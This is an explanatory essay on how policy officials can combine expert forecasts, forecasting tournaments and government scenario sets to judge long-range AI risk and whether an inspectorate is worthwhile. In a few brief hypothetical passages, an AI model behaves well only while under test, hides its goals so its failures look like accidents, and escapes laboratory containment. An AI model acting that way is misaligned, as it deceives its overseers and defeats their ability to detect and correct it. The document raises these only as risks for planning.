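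For the 10 billion accident in the earlier example, the inspectorate is worth 1.16 billion using the mean of the experts' answers, 500 million using the median and 570 million using the pooled odds. If it cost 600 million, only the mean would justify it, even though all three figures come from the same answers.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers. If the most worried expert said 80% instead of 40%, the mean would rise to 19.6% and the pooled odds to 8.0%, while the median would stay at 5%. The pooled odds are very sensitive to answers near 0%, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined figure 0% whatever the others think. The official should choose her rule before she sees any answers, or she may be tempted to choose the one that supports the policy she prefers.

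Real answers vary at least as much as those of the five invented experts. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A newspaper could report either the median or the mean, but a minister should also see the range.

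Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Combining forecasts improves them because different people make different mistakes, but if the models have learned from the same articles, averaging their answers won't remove the mistakes in those articles.

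### How wording and the choice of experts change the result

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116.

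Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. They may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although the question was only about what would be possible. Respondents to the 2016 survey also expected full automation of labour much later, with a 50% chance in 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

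A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half estimated its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

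AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 50% dates had moved to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, still 56 years apart. The median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the size of the increase in concern depends on whether the median or the mean is used. The researchers answered in December 2024, about 21 months before the survey was published.

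AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the forecast instead of a single year. One suggested summary, which combines forecasts about tasks and occupations, is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be possible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. A minister would see from this that an inspectorate might have twenty years to prepare or eighty, and that experts don't rule out less than twenty.

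Survey results can also depend on which experts answer. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the newer survey replied, and it analysed 1,580 answers after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. Their views may well differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than laboratory staff about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Laboratory staff may know about unpublished progress, or they may believe in rapid progress because they chose to work on it, and interviews can't separate the two explanations.

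Self-selection can affect a survey's results more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a similar question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date differed slightly, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. If the official invites volunteers to join her panel, she'll have the same problem. She can reduce it by choosing people from a list, reporting the answers of laboratory staff and academics separately, and giving half of each group a different wording to see how much the answers change.

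### Calibration and training

Experts can be knowledgeable and still misjudge how much they know. The Government Office for Science's *Behavioural Insights* (2019) describes a general knowledge quiz that the Behavioural Insights Team gave its newsletter readers. On average, they got 60% of the answers right but were 72% confident. A well-calibrated group would have been about 60% confident. The quiz tested newsletter readers on facts they could have looked up, so the size of the error may not carry over to specialists' forecasts.

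A useful forecast needs more than good calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones on days when it doesn't. The Brier score rewards both abilities.

According to the same government article, one study found that superforecasters improved their accuracy by 6–11% after only an hour of training. The figure matches the results of the Good Judgment Project, which tested training on ordinary volunteers, not superforecasters. The project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. It randomly assigned volunteers to a short course or no training, then compared their Brier scores on questions about world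 affairs. It used the term "superforecasters" for roughly the top 2% of forecasters, whom it identified later from their results.

The difference matters to the official, who can't fill her panel with people from the top 2%. If an hour's course helps ordinary volunteers, it may help her experts too. Trainees learned, for example, to begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. To estimate whether parliament will pass an inspection law this year, they would first count how many such bills passed in previous years. An improvement of 6–11% would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but the course takes only an hour. We can't tell from the trials whether it helps with events that have no base rate.

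### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Training and scoring might make individuals better forecasters without making them agree more. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them 172 questions over four months about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments before revising their forecasts for the last time. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

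Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind this design, which was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge. Their estimates remained far apart. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century as roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. The inspectorate in the earlier example breaks even at 1%, which lies between the two medians.

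Each side had a reason to hold its position. People often choose to work on AI risk because they already think it serious, so superforecasters could discount the experts' alarm. Experts could doubt that a good record on elections and border disputes shows much skill at forecasting a technology without precedent. Months of argument can't remove these doubts, but they might be resolved by the outcomes of questions that resolve earlier.

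By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and both groups had badly underestimated the systems' performance.

| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the result that occurred | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
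| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad figures are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong on all four tests, but this doesn't show that they are also closer to the truth about extinction.

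The results on the other questions weaken that conclusion. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

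Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The official should therefore draw the trend line herself before paying for a panel, then ask the panel to give reasons for departing from it.

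The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts. This makes it easier to see whether the same people have changed their minds. AI Impacts contacts a new sample for each survey, so its results can change just because different people answered.

The panel's experts disagree widely even about measurable events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a 2025 round in which they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. The median expert still expected AI to have a large effect on society, comparable to a "technology of the century". Portfolio adds that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts,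 and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also led a 2026 study that separates progress in AI from its effects. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's commentary, reports that Karger's team questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, though the superforecasters leaned towards slow progress and views varied widely within each group. Even if progress was rapid, only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. The official should therefore ask separately about AI's capabilities and their effects, because experts who agree about the technology may still disagree about the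 effects that matter to an inspectorate.

### From short-range skill to long-range risk

Forecasters earn their records on questions that resolve within a few years and often resemble earlier events. Nobody has a record on permanent loss of human control over AI. Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to that one, and the official can't use the near-zero correlations from the tournament to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%. The correlations don't prove that skill fails to carry over, because thirty-eight questions are a small sample and chance affects everyone's score.

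One reply is to keep asking questions that resolve at intermediate dates. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The institute will then be able to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the whole century. Some of these questions will help less than others. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, too close to show which group forecasts better. Even a perfect record over eight years would not show that someone can forecast accurately to 2100.

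Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions whose answers they won't live to see. Two groups consider the question separately, and the organisers reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median. If she expects the other group to think carefully, her best strategy is to think carefully too. She gets her reward this year instead of in 2100. But if both groups share a mistaken belief, forecasters earn rewards for repeating it, so the method cannot show that their forecasts are right.

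Conditional forecasts connect a distant event to an earlier one. The official could ask her panel for the chance of a serious accident by 2045 if a test has done $10 million of damage by the end of 2030, and the chance if none has. Suppose the panel answers 20% and 2%, and puts the chance of the early damage at 30%. The overall chance of a serious accident is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%. In January 2031 she will know which case applies, and the panel's estimate should move to about 20% or 2% unless other news has changed it. The early damage would therefore make a good signpost. If the panel had answered 8% and 7%, learning which case applied would barely change the estimate.

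If she asks the panel for the chance of an accident with an inspectorate and without one, it may give the higher figure for the case with an inspectorate. That wouldn't mean inspection causes accidents, because governments tend to create inspectorates when they are already worried. To learn what an inspectorate would change, she should ask the panel to imagine the same developers, models and level of public concern in both cases.

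She can't use any of these methods to determine whether 3% or 0.4% is nearer the truth, so the objection stands on that point. But she can use them to replace part of a long-range guess with questions that will have answers in 2028 or 2030, and revise her advice once she has those answers. Until then, she has good reason to distrust any inspectorate plan that makes sense at only one of the two figures.

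## Building a set of scenarios

The official now has a list of critical uncertainties from her scan and some probabilities from her experts, but she still has no picture of several uncertain events happening together. Suppose developers lose control of the models they test in the same years that they stop admitting foreign inspectors. The country would most need an inspectorate when the inspectorate could do the least. A scenario that includes both events would show her this problem, but separate forecasts about containment and access would not.

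### How 32 futures became five

The UK government has built two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030 and explained its method both times. The first set is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and was put together quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for the scenarios and a related paper.

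The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves and how far countries would cooperate. It grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. For each heading, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Under ownership and access, for example, either big technology companies control the leading models or many start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The office admits that such either-or choices are unrealistic, but the team needed a manageable number of futures to compare.

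Five headings with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and the experts' votes helped the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up. The experts didn't vote on likelihood, so these five scenarios are not necessarily more probable than the other eight.

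The team wrote the full stories only after that, including the events that might lead to each version of 2030. Some developments form the background to all five scenarios because experts were fairly sure of them. For instance, frontier models keep improving for the next few years, and a few companies remain at or close to the front.

### Striking out combinations

This way of comparing outcomes is called morphological analysis. The official can try it with three uncertainties of her own: how fast AI progresses, whether the United States and China cooperate on AI or race each other, and whether developers admit foreign inspectors. If each has two possible outcomes, they combine into eight futures, and she can cross out the ones that don't make sense.

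| Future | AI progress | United States and China | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | Cooperate | Admitted |
| B | Slow | Cooperate | Refused |
| C | Slow | Race | Admitted |
| D | Slow | Race | Refused |
| E | Fast | Cooperate | Admitted |
| F | Fast | Cooperate | Refused |
| G | Fast | Race | Admitted |
| H | Fast | Race | Refused |

Governments in a race for military advantage are unlikely to let a third country's inspectors into their laboratories, so C and G can be dropped. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method for its own AI scenarios. It excluded an AI arms race without rapid progress because it thought governments would make AI a security priority only if AI was greatly speeding up its own development. The same reasoning removes D, which leaves A, B, E, F and H.

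The official removed three of the eight futures by judging only two pairs of outcomes. Judging pairs saves more work as the number of factors grows. CFG used nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of outcomes. Each pair it ruled out removed up to 128 combinations.

The official can also easily strike out too many futures. D is consistent, since governments might start a race because they expect fast progress and later find that it has slowed. The UK's newer set includes a future rather like D, in which AI progress slows while export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of computing power. Rules based on logic are safer, such as the rule that an American company can't be a year ahead of all its rivals if the leading Chinese developer is six months behind it. For any other rule, the official should write down her reason, so that a colleague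 can restore the future if the reason turns out to be wrong.

CFG also left out some futures that it considered plausible. One was a future in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. CFG omitted it because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the set small. A small set saves readers time, but someone who sees only the finished scenarios could assume the missing future is unlikely.

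### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published the second British set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. The office wrote it with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The team kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, which it had previously counted under use. It separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs.

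Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5 instead of just two extremes. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so any set small enough for people to read is a tiny sample. The office chose five scenarios, four of which derive from scenarios in the 2023 set.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
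|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and everyone can afford the results. A 5 for security means that AI systems generally do what their operators intend, and a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. These scores come from the headings of the written scenarios. The chart descriptions differ slightly, and Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its heading but 2 in an annex, so a one-point difference means little.

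The capability scores follow three trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Even a capability score of 1 represents AI well beyond today's systems. In Slow Burn, which has that score, AI writes nearly all software.

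The Transformation Economy scenario shows how the scores turn into a story. Two American companies supply the leading systems, so the scenario scores 1 for distribution. From 2029, AI can do most work that can be done remotely, and businesses adopt it quickly. Only half of the people it replaces find new jobs. British unemployment rises to recession levels, while much of the profit goes abroad. The systems are fairly safe, although criminals and hostile states still misuse them.

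In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI is just as capable, but laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. Allied countries also agree on safety standards. Comparing two scenarios with the same technology shows how much outcomes depend on other factors.

The set has no counterpart to Take-Off in which AI surpasses experts but countries cooperate. The official would have to write that scenario herself to examine whether an inspectorate would work in it. She would also have to extend all five existing scenarios, because her question runs to 2040 and the office offers only a short outlook beyond 2030.

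### Leaving out the government's own policy

Both British sets assume that the UK government introduces no new policy on AI. An official deciding whether to create a British inspectorate couldn't use a scenario in which one had already prevented a serious accident, because she would have nothing to compare it with. For the same reason, medical researchers need a group of patients who haven't taken the new drug.

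This choice makes the scenarios look worse than the real future is likely to be. Most of the experts the Government Office for Science consulted in 2023 thought governments would have to act to control the risks, so the Office deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. It also described government inaction before 2030 as implausible. It added the Augmented Growth scenario to the 2026 set, partly to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

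The rule is hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so British ministers have presumably negotiated and signed an agreement. Anyone who tested the policy "join an international safety standard" against this scenario would find that the UK had already joined one.

In her own set of scenarios, the official should leave out what her government might do about AI but include what other governments might do. If a neighbouring country passes an inspection law, or the United States restricts exports of its best models, that is part of the world she has to prepare for.

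CFG included government responses in its scenarios. In one, the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large open-weight models in 2028, after a wave of automated hacking. Readers may find such a scenario more believable, but a minister who wants to test a similar ban first has to remove the one already in it.

### The OECD's four scenarios and CFG's five

The OECD's scenarios differ only in the technology. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research, interviewed nine experts, extended measured trends to 2030 and had an OECD expert group check the result. They rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every ability. The scores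 stay there if progress stalls, but if it accelerates they rise to 5 for seven abilities and to 4 for the two that involve handling the physical world.

Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario, along with a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft, for example, became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at about 500 knots because going faster was impractical. The four main scenarios assume that the nine abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants relax that assumption. In one, AI gets better at narrow problems in coding and mathematics but can't string tasks together to reach a larger goal.

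AI ownership, public attitudes and relations between countries appear only as factors that might speed up or slow down progress, so the official can't learn from this set whether developers would admit her inspectors. Unlike the British set, however, it includes a scenario in which progress stalls completely.

Part of the stall scenario was out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. In that scenario, AI in 2030 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take an expert four hours. The Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement that put the figure at 12 hours that same month. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

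CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The British team gave job losses their own scale in 2026, which shows that careful teams can disagree about what counts as a separate uncertainty. CFG grouped the combinations that passed its checks into about ten typical futures, then revised them with advice from 20 experts.

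The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five year-by-year scenarios, each with a shared opening and two endings that split at a particular event. In the scenario called Plateau, a leading company makes one last enormous attempt to train a better model in 2027. If the model disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool. If it succeeds, another company releases an open-weight model almost as good, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. An official can watch for an event like that training run. The British scenarios focus on 2030 itself, so an official using them would have to work out the turning points herself.

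CFG mostly left out daily life and individual industries. It also kept people with direct ties to AI companies out of its expert group, which reduced commercial influence but excluded some of the people who know best what the companies are building.

The OECD, CFG and the British government all treat both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration as plausible. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because CFG and the British team both thank Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, for his contributions. CFG also took encouragement from the first British set of scenarios when it chose its method.

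### Two axes and four worlds

A much quicker method is to choose two uncertainties and cross them. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI progress with the development of workers' skills to get four scenarios for 2030. The official could do the same with containment and access.

| | Developers admit foreign inspectors | Developers refuse them |
|---|---|---|
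| Developers contain the models they test | Inspectors find little wrong, and ministers ask why they are paying for them | The inspectorate has nothing to do, and few people notice |
| Developers often fail to contain them | Inspectors find serious faults and can warn hospitals and banks | Tests abroad damage the country, and inspectors learn of it from the news |

A team can produce this table in an afternoon, and a minister can remember it. It works best if the two uncertainties are independent, as the British office also advises. For example, if every serious accident led developers to become more open, the scenario in the bottom right-hand cell would rarely occur.

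The choice of axes also limits what the team can discover. Relations between the United States and China no longer appear in the official's table, although they could affect both containment and access. If she had crossed economic growth with unemployment, none of her four scenarios would have included an accident.

CFG built its scenarios from nine factors but introduces the scenarios to readers with only two: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The official could likewise build her set from five or six uncertainties and put only the two most important on the minister's page.

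### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work, and Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities either. CFG considered assigning them but decided against it. Forecasters such as Philip Tetlock object that scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong and can't be used to decide what to do first.

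The British set is open to both complaints. The office expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so whatever happens by 2030, someone will be able to find a scenario that resembles it. The set is also hard to use for setting priorities because it gives no probabilities. An inspectorate that costs 100 million and prevents 1 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off, is worth building if that scenario is more than 10% likely. A minister who isn't given a probability will supply her own. She may treat the five scenarios as equally likely, which would make Take-Off 20% likely and the inspectorate worth building, although the office never said they were equally likely.

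Defenders of scenarios reply that assigning probabilities would imply knowledge that nobody has. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. A minister who reads that Take-Off has a 3% chance may also skip the scenario she would have learned most from. CFG left probabilities out so that policymakers would think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

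It is also technically difficult to assign probabilities to the British scenarios, because they aren't clearly defined events. They overlap and leave out most of the possible combinations, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Each scenario has only a tiny chance of all six scores turning out exactly as written. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new, which is almost certainly false.

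One organisation, the appliedAI Institute, does publish probabilities. Its German guide for decision-makers, *Preparing for the age of AI*, gave a 5% chance in August 2026 that AI progress would reach a plateau within 36 months. The guide's three futures differ only in how fast AI improves, so together they can cover every possible speed without overlapping. The institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* calls them "structured projections" rather than full scenarios. Adding more to a scenario makes its overall probability harder to estimate.

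If a policy does well in every scenario, or badly in every scenario, an official can advise on it without probabilities. The forecasters are right that officials need probabilities when a policy works in some futures and wastes money in others. For these cases, Tetlock and other forecasters propose using scenarios to choose the questions that forecasters then answer.

In Take-Off, for example, the US government keeps the most advanced systems to itself at first and gives its closest allies limited access several months later. The official can turn this into a question: "By 31 December 2028, will the US government have made a developer withhold its most capable model from foreign customers for at least three months?" She also needs to define Take-Off as an event, perhaps as AI outperforming experts at nearly all mental tasks by the end of 2030.

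Suppose her panel thinks a yes is 90% likely if Take-Off is coming and 15% likely if it isn't. A yes would then multiply the odds of Take-Off by 6 (0.90/0.15). An adviser who began at 5% should move to 24%, and one who began at 0.5% should move to about 3%. They would still disagree, but they would have settled in advance how much a yes should change their estimates. For another scenario, Open Frontier, she could ask how many months the best open-weight model will lag behind the best closed one at the end of 2028.

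This combination can't cover everything in a scenario. The leading AI system in Take-Off hides its goals, so its failures look like isolated accidents and the repairs seem to work. The answer to a question such as "Will a government confirm that a developer has lost control of a model?" could be no even if this scenario were happening. The official still needs the written scenario to describe dangers that no forecasting question would reveal in time.

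### Signs of a poor set

A set of scenarios works poorly if readers can immediately pick a favourite. When a team writes a good future, a bad one and one in between, most people will choose the one in between and treat it as a forecast. The OECD's set runs some risk of this, because the experts' expectations for 2030 matched its two middle scenarios. In the British set, the tempting favourite is Augmented Growth, which has an economic boom and 5s for security and cooperation, but the office gave it real drawbacks. Many workers lose skills and can't cope when their AI systems fail, and nobody can confirm which countries are obeying the safety standards.

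Scenarios that differ only in degree are also of little use. If the official wrote three futures with few, some and many accidents, she could conclude only that more accidents justify more inspection. She would learn more from futures in which the accidents have different causes. In one, models escape from laboratories abroad, and in another, criminals at home alter a model they have downloaded. Inspecting laboratories would help against the escapes but do little about the criminals. A table of scores like the British one makes it easy to spot scenarios that differ only in degree, because their scores would all rise together from one scenario to the next.

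The most awkward test is whether any of the futures would embarrass the government. If ministers have announced an inspectorate, the set needs a future in which it was a waste of money. Open Frontier could provide one, because too many companies and countries compete at the frontier for inspectors to visit them all, and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. If ministers oppose an inspectorate, Take-Off shows why they might regret it. Officials will be tempted to soften such a scenario before the minister reads it. If the official can't name a scenario that the minister would dislike seeing in a newspaper, her set is too comfortable.

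## How scenarios change the judgement of those who use them

The official's scenarios will probably change some minds. A minister who reads about models escaping from laboratories may become keener on an inspectorate, but her judgement hasn't necessarily improved. It has improved if she now allows for a danger she had overlooked, or is no longer sure of something she can't know. It hasn't improved if she thinks accidents are more likely only because she has just read about one.

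People who recommend scenarios often cite business successes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how, in 2001, the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 American shops. A scenario about a deregulated global market had convinced UPS's managers to invest in shops. Such stories are weak evidence, because a firm is less likely to publicise a purchase it made for a future that never arrived. Researchers have run a few experiments, which are a better guide.

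### Why added detail is convincing

People can find a specific story more believable than a general statement, even when the story must be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. For example, a friend is less likely to miss her train and be late for dinner than to be late for any reason.

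Experts make this error too. Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy* describes how Tversky and Kahneman asked policy experts about US-Soviet relations. On average, the experts gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations than to a break in relations for any reason. According to the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy*, separate groups judged the two statements. Nobody could therefore have taken the shorter one to mean a break in relations without an invasion.

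Part of the explanation is that a specific case can be easier to imagine than the broader category it belongs to, as Tversky and Kahneman note. An expert who considers a break in relations has to think of a cause herself, and if she can't, the event feels unlikely. The longer statement gives her a cause. Imagining an event can therefore make it feel more likely when it isn't. This is a form of availability bias in which the vivid example comes from a writer instead of the news.

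The higher estimate isn't always wrong. The experts who read about Poland may have learned of a real danger that the others had forgotten. A reader commenting on *Conjunction Fallacy* similarly notes that the inconsistency doesn't show which estimate to correct.

The official can help her readers find such inconsistencies. Before they see the scenarios, she asks how likely a serious accident is by 2036 from any cause. Afterwards she repeats the question and also asks how likely an accident is from each cause in the scenarios. If a reader puts the chance of an accident caused by an escape from a laboratory at 10% but the chance of an accident from any cause at 5%, the reader has to change one of those answers. The official can also ask in how many of 100 possible futures the accident happens. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this error much less often when they think in counts instead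 of probabilities.

### A story with six likely steps

Suppose an official hears a story about AI in six steps, each of which is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. To find the chance that the whole story comes true, the official multiplies the six probabilities.

| Step | Chance that this step and all earlier ones happen |
|---|---|
| AI systems do most of the programming at a leading developer | 80% |
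| The developer uses them to design its next model | 64% |
| The new model behaves well only when it is under test | 51% |
| The developer releases it without noticing | 41% |
| Hospitals in other countries come to depend on it | 33% |
| It fails, and the hospitals cancel operations for a week | 26% |

A listener who finds every step likely may well conclude that the story is likely, although it has only about a one in four chance of coming true. Each new step makes the story less probable but can also make it more convincing. The third step, for example, explains how the developer could make the mistake in the fourth. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. The story would have a 53% chance if each step were 90% likely, but only 12% if each were 70% likely.

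An adviser makes a different mistake by dismissing the danger to hospitals because this story is only 26% likely. Hospitals could also cancel operations because a criminal alters a model, or because a developer goes bankrupt and switches off its systems. If those two events had chances of 10% and 6%, and no two of the three could happen together, the total chance would be 42%. A minister deciding whether hospitals need backup systems should use the total.

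Many people learn about long-range AI risk from a single detailed story, such as AI 2027, which follows the technology almost month by month. The detail is useful because it lets critics challenge a particular step, which they can't do with a vague warning. But it also makes the story easier to imagine, and so more convincing than the evidence justifies. An official who presents such a story can counter this effect by listing the steps, asking for the probability of each one given the steps before it, and showing readers the product of those probabilities beside the story.

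### Experiments with students

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement and found only three, all with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014).

In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast business figures such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios. A student who had expected a margin between 8% and 12% might now say between 5% and 15%. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, this was probably an improvement. Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a detailed story makes an unlikely future feel possible and the student stops ruling it out. But the experiment had no control group, so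 students might have widened their ranges simply because they thought about the question again.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did have a control group, and their results seem to contradict Schoemaker's. In their study, 186 psychology undergraduates read no scenario, one or two, then forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

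The two results may be compatible, because Schoemaker measured ranges while this finding concerns students' stated confidence. A student can feel surer that she has thought a question through and still allow for a wide range of answers. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because only one of the experiments had a control group and because the MBA students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting.

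The third experiment examined framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A minister might support an inspectorate that "prevents nine accidents in ten" but reject one that "lets one accident in ten happen". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have worked through an impressive procedure may rate their decisions highly.

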